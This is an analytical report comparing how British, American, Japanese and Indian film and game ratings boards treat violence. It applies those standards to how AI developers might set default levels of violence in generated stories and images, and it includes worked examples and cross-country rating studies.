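# What national film and game ratings boards show about setting violence defaults for AI used worldwide

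## What ratings boards do, and what a violence default in an AI system is

A ratings board examines films, videos or games and assigns each one to an age category according to its content. This is called classification, though some boards call it certification. Every board considers violence, but boards often disagree about how much of it a given age group should see. Companies that build AI systems for writing stories or making pictures and video now face a similar decision. When someone asks for a scene with fighting in it and does not say how bloody it should be, the company's choices largely determine how much blood the scene contains.

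This report compares four ratings bodies: the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), the Motion Picture Association (MPA) in the United States, Japan's Computer Entertainment Rating Organization (CERO) and India's Central Board of Film Certification (CBFC). Their legal status ranges from a voluntary trade scheme to an arm of government. CERO rates only games, so the report also includes Eirin, Japan's film ratings body.

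### The four bodies

The British film industry set up the BBFC in 1912 to standardise decisions about films. The BBFC has no legal power of its own over cinemas, which local authorities license. The BBFC's *Film Licensing* explains that each licence must carry a condition that normally ties children's admission to the BBFC's ratings. A local authority can still change a rating, ban a film the BBFC has passed or allow one the BBFC has banned. Authorities rarely do this, but in 2002 several gave *Spider-Man* a local PG or PG12 when the BBFC had rated it 12. Videos and discs come under national law. The *Video Recordings Act 1984* lets a government minister designate an authority to decide whether a video is suitable for a certificate, with special regard to the chance that people will watch it at home. The BBFC holds this role, so it can refuse a video a certificate. Before designating an authority,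 the minister must be satisfied that there are arrangements for appeals and for taking account of public opinion. The minister may not issue guidance on what should count in judging a video suitable, which keeps the criteria at some distance from the government of the day. Streaming services work with the BBFC by voluntary agreement. The BBFC (2026) counted 27 such licensees, and 1,315 feature films classified for cinemas in 2025, of which 4% received an 18.

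In the United States, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade association of the major studios, rates films through a division called the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA). The scheme dates from 1968, and Joan Graves, in *Celebrating 50 Years of Movie Ratings*, written while she chaired CARA, describes it as the replacement for the Hays Code, the industry's earlier list of what was morally acceptable on screen, and as an alternative to censorship by the states. Under the MPA's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), raters must have a child between five and fifteen when they join and no other tie to the entertainment industry. CARA keeps most of their names secret to shield them from pressure. MPA members must submit their films, but other producers may release a film unrated, either by not submitting it or by turning down the rating it receives. None of the five ratings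 is a refusal in the British sense, since even the highest, NC-17, bars only children.

CERO, a non-profit organisation close to the games industry, began rating games in October 2002. It lists a former chief justice of Japan's Supreme Court as the head of its board, which also includes the chairman of the games trade association and the president of Eirin. The raters are members of the public, from their twenties to their sixties, and CERO excludes anyone connected with the industry. They place home games sold in Japan in one of five categories, A, B, C, D or Z. CERO's *Rating System* also sets an upper limit for each kind of content, and a game that exceeds any of these limits gets no rating.

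No act of Japan's parliament backs this system, which the legal scholar Yuichiro Tsuji describes as self-regulation without legally binding power. Lacking a rating can still stop a game's release. In October 2026, *注目インディー2作にCEROレーティングの壁か* (失野, 2026), an article on a Japanese games news site, reported that two independent games were on sale in Japan for Xbox but not for PlayStation 5 or Switch. It suggested that CERO's rating was the likely obstacle, and recalled an earlier PlayStation 5 release that its publisher cancelled because it had no rating. Local governments can also restrict sales. Game Developer's *Japanese retailers enforce restrictions on 18 rated games* describes a voluntary scheme of 2005 to stop shops selling 18-rated games to minors. The trade association announced the scheme after Kanagawa prefecture had barred minors from buying *Grand Theft Auto III*, partly to prevent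 more rules of that kind.

Eirin, which classifies films in Japan, grew out of a similar wish to limit the state's role. The wartime government censored films strictly, and the Allied occupation did so for a few years afterwards, then advised the industry to regulate itself on the American model. Eirin was founded in 1949. By its own account, critics objected that its examiners belonged to the industry that funded it, and in 1956 it reorganised with professors, lawyers and teachers as commissioners. A film without an Eirin certificate breaks no law, but the national theatre owners' association has a code that forbids member cinemas to show it. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Eirin had eight raters, who handle more than 800 films, trailers and flyers a year and use four levels: G, PG12, R15+ and R18+.

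India's CBFC is the only one of these bodies that belongs to the state. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting's *Central Board of Film Certification* describes it as a statutory body under the ministry, with a chairman and 12 to 25 members appointed by the central government. *The Cinematograph Act, 1952*, in India Code's January 2026 text, allows up to three years in prison for showing a film publicly without the board's certificate. The board can pass a film for everyone (U), for everyone with a parental-guidance marker at 7, 13 or 16 (UA), for adults (A) or for a particular profession or class of people (S). It can also order cuts or refuse the film. An applicant who objects has thirty days to appeal to the High Court. Even after the board has passed a film, the central government can declare it uncertified in all or part of the country, or suspend its showing for up to two months.

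### Classifying and censoring, advising and restricting

Classifying a work means saying which ages it suits, while censoring it means changing it or keeping it from everyone. The Indian statute lists both powers together, so the same board does both, sometimes to the same film. In Britain, different bodies have done the two. In 1997 the BBFC passed David Cronenberg's *Crash* uncut at 18, after a newspaper campaign to have it rejected, and Westminster and some other local authorities then banned it in their areas.

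A rating can influence what a film contains once it affects how many tickets the film can sell. CARA's rules state that its board does not determine what filmmakers may include. They also let a producer submit several versions of a film before accepting a rating, and let the chair give confidential advice on a script or single scenes beforehand. A studio that wants a PG-13 can keep trimming a fight until the film gets that rating, so audiences see a milder film even though nobody ordered the cuts.

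Ratings also differ in whether they restrict admission. An advisory rating informs viewers or parents and lets them decide, while a restrictive one bars people below a set age. India has both kinds. Under the Cinematograph Act, only parents and guardians enforce a UA marker, but anyone who shows an A film to a minor faces a penalty of up to 10,000 rupees for each person admitted. In the American scheme, PG and PG-13 are advisory and NC-17 is restrictive. R falls in between, since it admits under-17s only with a parent or adult guardian.

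Most boards supplement the age category with a content descriptor, a short label for what a work contains. The Motion Picture Association's descriptor covers only the material strong enough to have earned the rating, so a film rated R for "sexual content" may also contain PG-13-level violence that the label omits. The BBFC publishes longer notes. Its notes for the animated film *Forgotten Island* (2026) cover violence, threat and injury detail under separate headings, and describe the fights as punches and kicks, "often in a slapstick context".

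### How an AI system comes to have a default

A default is what an AI system does when nobody has told it otherwise. For example, a user might ask it to "write a battle scene for my novel" without naming a genre or readership, or indicating how graphic the fighting should be. Either a skirmish seen from a hilltop or a page of severed limbs would satisfy that request.

A model's default level of violence depends mostly on its training. A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text, after which it can imitate a children's adventure or a war memoir equally well. Further training, on example answers and graded responses, then favours some ways of answering over others. Developers may work from a written description of the behaviour they want. OpenAI calls its description the Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defines defaults as "overridable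 starting points", the model's best guess where nobody has stated a preference. A model has a default for battle scenes even if nobody at the company thought about them, because training will have pushed its answers in some direction. That default may differ from the written one. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the document or teach unintended behaviour, and that it can never cover every situation, so only tests on the finished system can establish its actual default.

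Three parties can shape the result: the developer that trains the model, the business customer that builds a product on it, and the user who types the request. (OpenAI's own documents use "developer" for the business customer; here the word means the company that makes the AI.) OpenAI ranks the three parties' instructions in a "chain of command", and the higher-ranked instruction prevails when two conflict. Suppose a company runs a story app for nine-year-olds, with a standing instruction to leave out blood and injury. The battle request then produces banners, shouting and a retreat, and a child who asks for more gore should not get it. A second company sells a drafting tool to horror novelists and permits graphic injury, so the same request can produce a much more gruesome scene. In a general-purpose chatbot with no such instruction, the user can ask for a grimmer scene. An adjustable setting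 is one that the developer lets businesses or users change within limits it sets, while a hard limit is a restriction that no business or user can change.

How easily a default can be changed also matters. OpenAI separates defaults that context alone may change, such as tone and style, from those that only an explicit instruction can override, such as truthfulness. If gore were treated like tone, a user who pasted in three brutal chapters would get a brutal fourth without asking, whereas if it needed an explicit instruction, the fourth chapter would leave out the gore until the user asked for it. OpenAI also applies extra safeguards to users under 18.

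A regional default depends on the country where someone uses the system, so the battle request might produce a milder scene in Mumbai than in Manchester. The term applies whether or not the user can change the setting. If an adult can switch it off, the default resembles an advisory rating, but if no one can, it is a hard limit within that country and much closer to a cut ordered by the CBFC.

In general, a default is more like a cut than a rating, because it changes what the user receives, whereas a rating leaves the film as it was. Unlike with a cut, the user can often ask for the missing material, provided they realise that a bloodier version was available. An AI system could also classify as the boards do, by writing the scene in full and attaching a content descriptor. A developer could choose to add this feature whatever the default was.

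All of this concerns depicted violence, meaning violence shown in a story, picture or video. Instructions for real violence are a separate matter, even in fiction. If the battle scene has a sapper laying a charge under a wall, his fear, the fuse and the blast's effect on the men above are depiction. A working recipe for the explosive would be as usable in a novel as in a manual, and a request for one falls under the hard limits that OpenAI reserves mainly for catastrophic risk, direct physical harm and breaches of law. Ratings boards seldom have to make this distinction, although Indian law forbids certifying any film likely to incite an offence.

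### Where the comparison with film breaks down

The boards developed their methods for a kind of object that AI systems do not produce. The main differences are these:

- A film is finished before anyone rates it. CARA issues a rating only after its board has viewed the completed picture. The AI's battle scene does not exist until someone asks for it, so the developer has to make rules for scenes that nobody has written yet.
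- A film stays the same, and one decision covers every showing. CARA's rating applies to a single version. The BBFC classified the standard and ScreenX versions of *Forgotten Island* a week apart, though their running times differ by one second. The same request to an AI system can produce a different scene each time, and no earlier decision covers the new one.
- Films are public. Parents who thought a 15 too strict for *Billy Elliot* in 2000 complained to their local authorities, and several areas issued their own certificates. Often only one person ever sees a given AI output, so nobody else is in a position to object to it.
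- A cinema has a box office where staff can look at the customer. An AI system may have only the typed words to go on, unless the service uses age assurance, which means any method of checking or estimating a user's age.
- A cinema audience has no hand in the film. The AI user can ask for the scene again, bloodier or milder, and keep asking.

Some of these gaps are smaller for games, because what appears on the screen depends partly on the player. CERO rates everything recorded in the game, including material players can reach only through hidden commands. This works because the publisher can submit all of that content before the game goes on sale, whereas the developer of an AI system has no equivalent to submit.

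## The written rules on violence in Britain, the United States, Japan and India

The British and American rules on violence describe how much violence suits each age category, so a reader can make a fair guess at a film's rating. The Japanese and Indian rules mostly list what a work must not contain, and they give little guidance on how much violence separates one age category from the next. An AI developer could turn a description of PG-level violence into an instruction for a model, but would have much less to work with if given only an age, such as "suitable for thirteen and over".

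### Britain

The BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* (2024) announced the guidelines now in force. A separate BBFC guide to violence sets out what they allow in each category:

- U: Violence should be "very mild", and the context should justify it, for instance because the scene is comic, animated or wholly unrealistic. Any injury is brief and undetailed. As a rule of thumb, a U should be unlikely to unsettle a four-year-old.
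- PG: Violence is mild, though stronger moments can appear where the context justifies them. Blood may appear briefly. The child the BBFC has in mind here is about eight.
- 12A in cinemas, 12 on video: Violence may be moderate but should not dwell on detail. Gory images should be infrequent and need a justification, such as a medical or fantasy setting.
- 15: Violence may be strong, without a sustained focus on the infliction of pain or on victims' suffering. The strongest gory images can appear where the context justifies them, as in a war film. Prolonged sadistic violence is "unlikely to be acceptable".
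- 18: Adults should be free to choose their own entertainment. The BBFC is most likely to make an exception where it sees a risk of harm to individuals or, through their behaviour, to society. One of its examples is the detailed portrayal of violent or dangerous acts.

Prolonged sadistic violence is usually rated 18, where it is subject to the same harm test as all other content. The U and PG ratings are only advice to parents. In cinemas, children under 12 must be with an adult to see a 12A film, and nobody below the stated age may see a film rated 15 or 18.

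The guide does not define "mild", "moderate" or "strong", but it lists what examiners should consider: how detailed and frequent the violence is, its context, and whether it is treated realistically or in a comic, stylised or fantastical way. A rating tends to be higher if a work shows gore, dwells on a victim's pain, includes techniques that viewers could easily copy, or glamorises easily available weapons such as knives. The BBFC rarely allows domestic abuse at U or PG, because realistic violence may affect children more when it happens at home or at school, where they ought to feel safe. It is also unlikely to pass content made up of wrestling or similar sports at those levels, since audiences worry about young children copying the moves.

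Humour, fantasy and fast-moving action count towards a lower rating. In one scene of *Wonka* (2023), a comically inept policeman ducks the hero's head in a fountain. The BBFC thought the comedy softened the scene enough for a PG, but found the ducking too detailed and too dangerous in real life for a U.

Most of the BBFC's guidance on violence concerns pictures, but the board also considers verbal references to violence. The more detailed and disturbing a description is, the higher the rating is likely to be. This principle is the part of the guide most directly relevant to an AI system that writes prose, but it is general, and the guide gives no scale for applying it.

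### The United States

Two documents describe the American standard. The Motion Picture Association (MPA)'s rules of 2020 define each of the five ratings in a short paragraph. The Classification and Rating Administration's *Ratings Guide*, written for parents, does not replace the rules but is far more specific. Deseret News (2025) reported that the MPA put the new guide online with little publicity and had previously disclosed few details of how it assesses films.

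| Rating | Violence in the 2020 rules | Violence in the guide for parents |
|---|---|---|
| G | "Minimal" | Usually none; any violence is comic, absurd or very mild, and harms nobody |
| PG | Some, but not so intense that parents need a strong caution | Shoving, fist fights, slapstick and unrealistic weapons; usually no blood, visible wounds or on-screen deaths |
| PG-13 | "Generally not both realistic and extreme or persistent violence" | Some realism, or frequent violence; some blood, with little or no lingering detail |
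| R | May include "intense or persistent violence" | More realistic, with evident wounds; may include gore, torture, dismemberment and decapitation |
| NC-17 | Violence that most parents would consider too strong for their children | Very realistic and possibly exceptionally graphic or brutal; may be prolonged and detailed |

Under the PG-13 wording, a film generally moves up to R when its violence is both realistic and either extreme or persistent. Realistic violence can stay at PG-13 if it is neither. Frequent violence can stay there if it is not realistic, so a PG-13 superhero film can have two hours of almost continuous fighting, provided that nobody's injuries look real.

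The word "generally" gives raters even more discretion. The rules are more specific about swearing and drugs. One of the harsher sexual words, used as an expletive, initially requires a PG-13, and a second requires an R unless two-thirds of the raters vote that most American parents would find PG-13 appropriate. Any drug use also initially requires at least a PG-13. The rules set no comparable threshold for violence, so no number of deaths or amount of blood determines a rating.

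The guide's list of content descriptors is the closest it comes to fixed thresholds, because it gives the ratings at which each phrase usually appears. "Fantasy" violence takes place in an otherworldly setting, lacks realism and goes with PG. "Creature" violence, in which the attacker is not human, is usually PG-13. "Gore" means R, and "bloody" generally does too, though it can also mark a strong PG-13. "Disturbing" violence can be PG-13 or R and includes attacks on children, violence against oneself, and hateful or discriminatory violence. "Strong bloody violence" belongs at the upper end of R, while "strong/bloody violence" is a step lower because the slash means that much of the violence is strong or bloody but not both.

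CARA assigns the rating its board believes would best reflect the view of most American parents. Parents can learn from the guide what an R usually means, but in a disputed case the raters' sense of other parents' views prevails over any phrase in it. Each rater fills in a preliminary ballot before the group discusses the film, then a final one once the group has agreed on a rating. CARA keeps the ballots confidential.

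### Japan

CERO has amended its code of ethics many times since 2002 and dates the current edition to March 2025. The September 2011 edition, CERO (2011), sets out the scheme in detail. Individual clauses may have changed since, but CERO's current rating page still lists the same six types of violence, with an upper limit for each.

Under the code, reviewers first look for banned expressions. If they find none, they choose a category based on the kinds of content in the game and how far each one goes: A for all ages, B for 12 and over, C for 15 and over, D for 17 and over, or Z for 18 and over only. The six types of violence are blood, severed or missing body parts, corpses, killing and wounding, horror, and fighting.

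To judge how strong a depiction is, reviewers consider whether it is direct or indirect, whether it presents the act approvingly or disapprovingly, whether it arises naturally or necessarily in the game, and whether it is central to the theme or part of the background. They also ask whether an ordinary person would find the content unreasonably disgusting, antisocial or sensational.

A publisher can't tell from any of this how much blood would move a game from a C rating to a D. The code leaves the standards for choosing a category to separate internal rules. The British guide also relies on undefined words, but it at least uses different words for different ages, while the Japanese code has one set of considerations for all categories from A to Z.

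The code is more definite about what even a Z game may not contain, though its bans still depend partly on reviewers' judgment. Its list of banned violence has five entries, covering bleeding, dismemberment, corpses, killing or wounding, and horror, but each applies only to depictions that give an "extremely cruel" impression. Reviewers therefore have to decide whether a severed arm looks cruel enough to ban. A game also may not make mass killing or assault its aim unless its theme requires this, present abuse approvingly, encourage crime, or contain excessive violence that the work does not need. CERO can add to the list as social conditions change, and a note tells reviewers to interpret the bans in keeping with the purpose of the Z category, which CERO created after first writing the code.

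CERO's code for games addresses only indirectly whether committing violence with a controller is worse than watching it. Reviewers examine a game's "system", meaning its structure and mechanics, and the ban on mass killing as an aim could apply to what a player has to do to win. But the code does not list the player's control among the factors for judging the degree of violence.

The code also limits CERO's review of online games to each game's basic framework, excluding the parts that users can change, such as message boards. Much of what an AI system produces would arguably be excluded under the same rule, since the user's request shapes it.

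### India

India's board follows guidelines that the central government issues under section 5B of the Cinematograph Act. The Government of India's *Guidelines For Certification Of Films For Public Exhibition* (1991) were the basic text for almost 35 years, until the ministry notified a revised version on 16 September 2026. According to Mid-Day's *CBFC introduces new film certification rules after 35 years* (2026), the revision keeps several provisions on violence, and its key changes include a compulsory warning on scenes involving illegal drugs.

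Under the 1991 text, the board must ensure that films do not glorify or justify violence, and do not depict criminals' methods or anything else likely to incite an offence. Films should not needlessly show cruelty to animals, or children as victims, perpetrators or forced witnesses of violence. They should avoid sexual violence against women or, where it is relevant to the theme, keep it to a minimum and show no details.

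The broadest clause bars "pointless or avoidable scenes of violence, cruelty and horror", violence "primarily intended to provide entertainment", and scenes that may desensitise or dehumanise people. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting quoted this clause and those on glorification and children when it told Parliament which guidelines apply to violent scenes. Business Standard's *From anti-national to offensive content* (2026) describes the revised version in slightly milder terms, saying that films may not show criminals' methods in a way that could facilitate or encourage crime and that the guidelines discourage violence the story does not need. The milder wording may be the newspaper's paraphrase rather than a change in the rule.

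Taken literally, the clause on entertainment would exclude much commercial action cinema. Under the same document, the board must also avoid "unduly" curbing artistic expression, judge a film by its overall impact, and consider the period it depicts and the standards of the people it concerns. These provisions let the board pass a violent film, but they give a producer little certainty beforehand that it will.

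Under India's rules, films also must not endanger public order or the security of the state, strain friendly relations with other countries, or promote "communal" attitudes, meaning here hostility between religious communities. A bloodless film about a riot could face more objections under these clauses than a gory ghost story. Business Standard mentions a war drama about the 2020 clash between Indian and Chinese troops whose certificate has reportedly been delayed because of its China-related content. The CBFC also takes guidance from other laws, including those on cruelty to animals, sexual offences against children and atrocities against Scheduled Castes and Tribes.

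The age categories apply in addition to these rules. A U film should be suitable for a whole family, including children, to watch together. Deccan Herald's *Government notifies age-based categories for certification, exhibition of films* quotes the May 2025 notification that defined the middle tiers. A U/A 13+ film is suitable for children aged thirteen and over, and for younger children with parental guidance. The definitions of U/A 7+ and U/A 16+ differ only in the age. None of these three definitions describes the violence that belongs at that level. An A certificate is for films that satisfy the guidelines but are suitable only for adults, so the bans apply to adult films too.

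India's separate code for streaming services ties violence to age slightly more closely. Under the text reproduced on itlaw.in, stronger depictions of violence may receive a higher classification, and the most challenging themes are unlikely to be appropriate at the junior levels. Much still depends on what the person classifying the work considers strong.

### What each text counts

The table below compares only the written criteria. A factor missing from a board's criteria may still influence its raters. American raters, for example, can consider anything they think most parents would care about.

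| Factor | Britain | United States | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail of injury | Yes, with a separate limit at each level up to 15 | Yes, from no visible wounds at PG to gore at R | Yes; blood, severed parts and corpses are separate types | Named only for sexual violence against women |
| Realism | Yes; fantasy or comedy can lower a rating | Yes; it is half of the PG-13 test | Not named | Not named |
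| Context | Yes; it can justify stronger images | Yes; raters consider the whole film, and descriptors reflect genre | Yes; necessity and importance to the theme | Yes; overall impact, period and whether a scene is avoidable |
| Who commits the violence, and whether it is punished | No general rule | Non-human attackers have their own descriptor; punishment not named | Approval or disapproval of the act counts; punishment not named | No glorifying or justifying; special care with child perpetrators; punishment not named |
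| Ease of imitation | Yes; copyable techniques and accessible weapons | Only for reckless behaviour in PG-level action | Not named, though games may not encourage crime | Yes; criminals' methods |
| Interactivity | Not named | Not named | Reviewers examine game mechanics but have no separate test for player control | Not named |
| Public order | Only as harm to society through viewers' behaviour | Not named | Partly, through bans on encouraging crime and on one-sided attacks on real peoples or religions | Yes, along with state security and foreign relations |

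None of the four sets of rules makes a rating depend on whether the story punishes a violent character. The Japanese and Indian rules come closest, because they consider whether the work presents violence approvingly. A film or game in which a murderer goes free can satisfy either set if it plainly presents the murder as terrible.

The texts differ more on realism. In Britain and the United States, a lack of realism can lower a rating. Neither the Japanese code nor the Indian guidelines have a written rule to that effect, although an examiner may find a cartoon wound less cruel than a lifelike one. AI developers would have to decide whether realism should matter, because a model can write the same killing as slapstick or as a police report.

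### The top of each scale

The four texts also treat adults differently. The American scheme allows adults to see every category of violence, and the Classification and Rating Administration states that even an NC-17 rating is not a judgement that a film is obscene or pornographic.

In Britain, the BBFC presumes that adults should be free to choose what they watch, and it overrides that presumption only on narrow grounds, chiefly harm. It may have to pass a scene at 18 even if it finds the scene repellent, unless it sees a risk to viewers or to people they might hurt. If it sees such a risk in a video, it can refuse a certificate, and the distributor then cannot legally sell the video in Britain.

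CERO's limit depends on the impression a depiction makes. Reviewers can refuse to rate a game because its corpses look extremely cruel, without finding that anyone would come to harm. Under the 2011 code, CERO has to give the publisher its reasons in writing. According to CERO's current account, publishers submit a video of typical play and the most extreme content, and a publisher who does not accept the result can revise the game and submit a new video. So in practice the banned list is partly a list of things to tone down before release.

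The Indian board has the widest powers over what adults see. It can cut or refuse a film on grounds ranging from inciting crime to contempt of court.

An AI developer faces a similar choice when it sets hard limits for adults. Under the British model, it would refuse a violent scene only if the scene seemed likely to lead people to cause harm or if someone could use it to do so. Under the Japanese model, it could also refuse a scene that was harmless but exceptionally cruel. The American model has no hard limit on depicted violence, only a label and a bar on children, so applying it to AI would depend on age assurance.

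### A fantasy beheading and a domestic stabbing

In the first of two invented scenes, from a fantasy adventure, a hero beheads a charging ogre with a sword. Dark blood sprays, and the fight moves on. In the second, from a realistic drama, a man stabs his wife in their kitchen with a knife from the drawer. The wound bleeds, and the camera stays on her for a minute while she dies. Neither work contains any other serious violence. In the Japanese case, both scenes occur in games.

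The beheading has a good chance of getting a 12A in Britain. The BBFC allows gory images at 12A if they are infrequent and the context justifies them, and it lists fantasy as an example of such a context. A PG is harder to defend, because even a short shot of a severed head may not count as "mild". If the hero beheaded twenty more ogres in close-up, the film would probably move to 15. The BBFC gave a 15 to *The Suicide Squad* (2021), which has beheadings and torn bodies, partly because the comedy and fantasy reduced their impact.

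The stabbing would start at a higher category. It is probably ruled out of 12A because spending a minute on a dying woman dwells on detail. The choice between 15 and 18 depends on whether that minute is a "sustained focus" on her suffering. The guide doesn't specify how long a sustained focus is, so the examiners have to decide, with help from precedents such as the 18 for *Once Upon a Time… in Hollywood* (2019), in which a man smashes a woman's head against walls and furniture until much of her face caves in. The BBFC would also note the domestic abuse in its content advice.

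Under the American documents, the beheading would probably be rated PG-13 or R. Fantasy violence goes with PG and creature violence usually with PG-13, but the guide lists decapitation under both R and "gore". PG is probably too low, since PG films usually show no blood or on-screen deaths. PG-13 is possible because R-rated violence "may include" decapitations, but no rule requires an R for every decapitation. The raters would have to decide whether a single ogre's head counts as gore or only as some blood with no lingering detail.

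The stabbing is easier to rate. It is realistic, and the guide mentions evident stab wounds as typical of R. A lingering death with visible bleeding is hard to describe as less than extreme, though the only argument for PG-13 is that a single killing is not persistent. An NC-17 would require something far more graphic. A ten-year-old could see the film with a parent under an American R, but a British cinema would have to turn the child away from a 15 even with a parent.

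For the Japanese games, the code identifies the relevant types of content but does not give the thresholds for each rating. The beheading involves blood, a severed body part and a killing. The stabbing involves blood, a killing, crime and probably abuse. Reviewers would first decide whether either scene looks extremely cruel, in which case the game would get no rating. Otherwise it could receive any category that the internal rules allow. The code does not specify whether violence to an ogre's body counts for less than violence to a woman's. Reviewers might also treat the stabbing more leniently because the game portrays the husband with evident disapproval. An outsider could not tell from the code which game would get the higher rating. A developer setting a Japanese default for its AI system would have to infer the thresholds from games that CERO has already rated.

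Read literally, India's 1991 guidelines reverse the British and American order. They bar violence whose main purpose is to entertain, whatever the film's certificate, and the beheading is there to entertain. The stabbing has a stronger case for being shown if the drama is about domestic violence and does not justify it, because the scene is then neither pointless nor avoidable. The board would have grounds to object if a child character were forced to watch without good reason, or if it thought the scene degraded women.

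The board probably would not apply the entertainment clause so strictly to one ogre. If it did not, both films would still need a certificate, and the text gives almost no guidance on which one. The beheading might get U/A 7+ or U/A 13+, and the stabbing U/A 16+ or A, but these are guesses based only on the ages. The board could also pass either film with cuts, so an audience could not tell from the certificate how much of the scene the producer had originally submitted.

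## How different boards judged the same films and games

Many films and games receive ratings in several countries, so boards' decisions can be compared as well as their rules. Western games boards mostly agree on which titles are stronger. Boards differ more over the age at which a title becomes acceptable, and film boards also differ over how much violence should count compared with sex or swearing. The sharpest disagreements about violence are over what is acceptable for adults. Japan's CERO has refused to rate games that adults in Britain and the United States could buy uncut.

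### How strict each country is

*The antecedents and consequences of restrictive age-based ratings* (Leenders and Eliashberg, 2011) compared the ratings that nine countries gave to mainstream films, mostly from Hollywood, between April 1996 and the end of 2000. The study converted each rating into the youngest age at which someone could see the film without a parent. The United States was the strictest, averaging 14.1 years, followed by Australia at 13.0 and Britain at 12.8. Germany, Sweden and Hong Kong averaged between 10 and 11, Spain 7.7, Italy 2.7 and France 1.6.

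These averages cover different sets of films (227 in the United States but only 26 in Italy), so the authors also compared each country with the United States on the films they had in common. On 135 shared films, the American average was 13.9 and the British 12.8. On 107 films shared with Sweden, the American average was 14.2 and the Swedish 10.6. To check that one country had not simply received a shorter version, the authors repeated the comparison using only films with the same running time in both countries, and found similar gaps. But they measured running times in minutes, so the check would probably miss a few seconds of trimmed gore.

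The scale makes the United States look stricter than it is, because it counts an R as 17 and a British 15 as 15, though only the R admits younger children with a parent. The French average is also doubtful. In the study, 66% of films in France were open to all ages, and the next French category starts at 12, so the average must be at least about 4. France is among the most lenient countries on either figure.

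The same study estimated how much each kind of content added to a film's age rating, other things being equal. Violence added about three years, gore 2.6 and sex 1.7. Strong language added 0.8, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The content data came from the MPA's published reasons for its ratings, so "violence" here means violence that American raters thought worth mentioning. If a fight troubled the Swedish board but not the American one, the film would be counted as having no violence.

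Leenders and Eliashberg estimated that boards with experts in fields such as psychology or paediatrics gave ratings about eight years lower than boards made up of parents or other laypeople. However, only France and Italy had experts on their boards, so the difference could be due to something else about those two countries. Their finding that larger boards are stricter is also weak, because it is based on only nine boards.

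### How much violence counts

A country can be strict on average without being especially strict about violence. *What Matters in Movie Ratings?* (Price, Palsson and Gentile, 2014) examined more than 1,000 films, using measures of violence, sex and profanity from two review services, Screen It and Kids in Mind. It estimated how much weight each country gave to each kind of content when assigning a mature rating. Among English-speaking countries, the United States gave the most weight to profanity and the least to violence. Of all the groups of countries, the Scandinavian countries gave the most weight to violence and the least to sex.

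In Leenders and Eliashberg's data, the American board gave a PG-13 to both *Godzilla*, in which a monster wrecks New York, and the romantic comedy *My Best Friend's Wedding*. The Swedish board gave *Godzilla* an 11 and passed the comedy for all ages. Both Swedish ratings were lower, but only the Swedish board put *Godzilla* in a higher category than the comedy.

Newer figures support this. In 2024 Stephen Follows, a film industry data analyst, collected 44 countries' ratings of 5,918 films released between 2000 and 2023. He calculated how closely each country's ratings tracked the amount of violence in the films, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Norway scored 0.74, Sweden 0.71 and Britain 0.50, while Singapore and the United Arab Emirates scored lowest at 0.37. In *Which countries care most about sex in movies?*, Follows repeated the calculation for sexual content.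 Japan scored highest at 0.59, Britain and the United States both scored 0.44, and Sweden scored lowest at 0.16.

Follows's scores for violence are correlations, which do not measure how lenient a board is. If Norway lowered every rating by one category, its score would hardly change. Follows interprets a low score as leniency, but it may mean only that something other than violence, such as sex or religion, decides most of a country's ratings. The scores are better evidence of a board's priorities than of its strictness.

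Follows also based his measures of violence on the British and American versions of each film, although some countries receive cut versions. He argues that this matters little across thousands of films, because very few violent films have most of their violence cut for release abroad. That seems reasonable for a broad ranking, but less so for a country such as India, where the board itself can order cuts.

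None of these studies can account for cuts that distributors make before a board sees the film. Distributors have a commercial reason to make them, since Leenders and Eliashberg found that films with stricter ratings had weaker opening weekends, though not significantly different total takings. If a studio releases a version cut to get a PG-13 everywhere, the British and Swedish boards never see the original, so the three boards' ratings may look more alike than their standards are.

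Boards also divide films between categories very differently. *CineSubBench* (Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei, 2026) covers 1,012 films, all rated in the same ten countries, including Britain and the United States but not Japan or India. France put 72% of the films in one category, while Brazil's largest category held 31%. A parent can therefore often learn less from a French rating than from a Brazilian one, because most films get the same French rating.

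The researchers then asked nine language models to predict each country's rating from a film's subtitles. For France, the models were right 32% of the time on average, while always choosing the most common category would have been right 72% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was right only slightly more often than that, at 74%. When the models were wrong about France, their rating was too strict 95% of the time.

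The test used only dialogue, so it shows little about how the models would judge violence on screen. It does suggest that a developer who tells a model to "follow French standards" should not assume it will apply them correctly. A model that has learned a stricter country's standards could apply them in France without anyone having chosen that.

### Where games boards agree

*Video game rating systems in the US and Europe* (Dogruel and Joeckel, 2013) compared how the American ESRB, the pan-European PEGI and Germany's USK ordered 186 games from mildest to strongest. The games had been among the top sellers in Europe or the United States between 2008 and 2010. The American and pan-European orders were very close, with a correlation of 0.95. The German order was slightly further from both, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.87.

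About half of the games were in the lowest category that each system used, and these easy cases raise the correlations. The boards disagreed more about violent games. The ESRB rated two early *Call of Duty* games, which are military shooters, as suitable for 13-year-olds, while PEGI rated them for 16-year-olds and Germany's USK for adults only. The USK also refused to classify *Army of Two* and *Gears of War 2*.

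The boards' content descriptors show a similar pattern. PEGI put its violence label on all 32 games that the ESRB had marked for "intense violence", but on only 11 of the 29 marked for cartoon violence. The boards agreed on severe violence but differed on whether mild violence needed a label. They agreed much less on sexual content. PEGI labelled five games for it, and the ESRB gave a matching label to only one of them.

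Some differences between ratings have nothing to do with national taste. *QwenSafe* (2026), a paper on automated content labels for apps, reports that *The Sims FreePlay* was rated R18+ on Android and 15+ on Apple's store in the same region. Developers fill in a different questionnaire for each store, and the stores' stated reasons for the two ratings barely overlapped. Boards can also disagree about a matter of fact, such as whether a game contains loot boxes (random rewards that players can buy). *Beneath the label*, a 2023 study of loot box warnings, found that only 24 of the 74 games with a warning from either the ESRB or PEGI had one from both. Neither example concerns violence, but both are reasons to be cautious about treating every gap between ratings as cultural.

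### What publishers removed for Japan

Evidence about CERO comes mostly from press reports on individual games. The press seldom covers violent games that CERO passes unchanged, so the reported cases help locate CERO's upper limit but can't show how often publishers exceed it.

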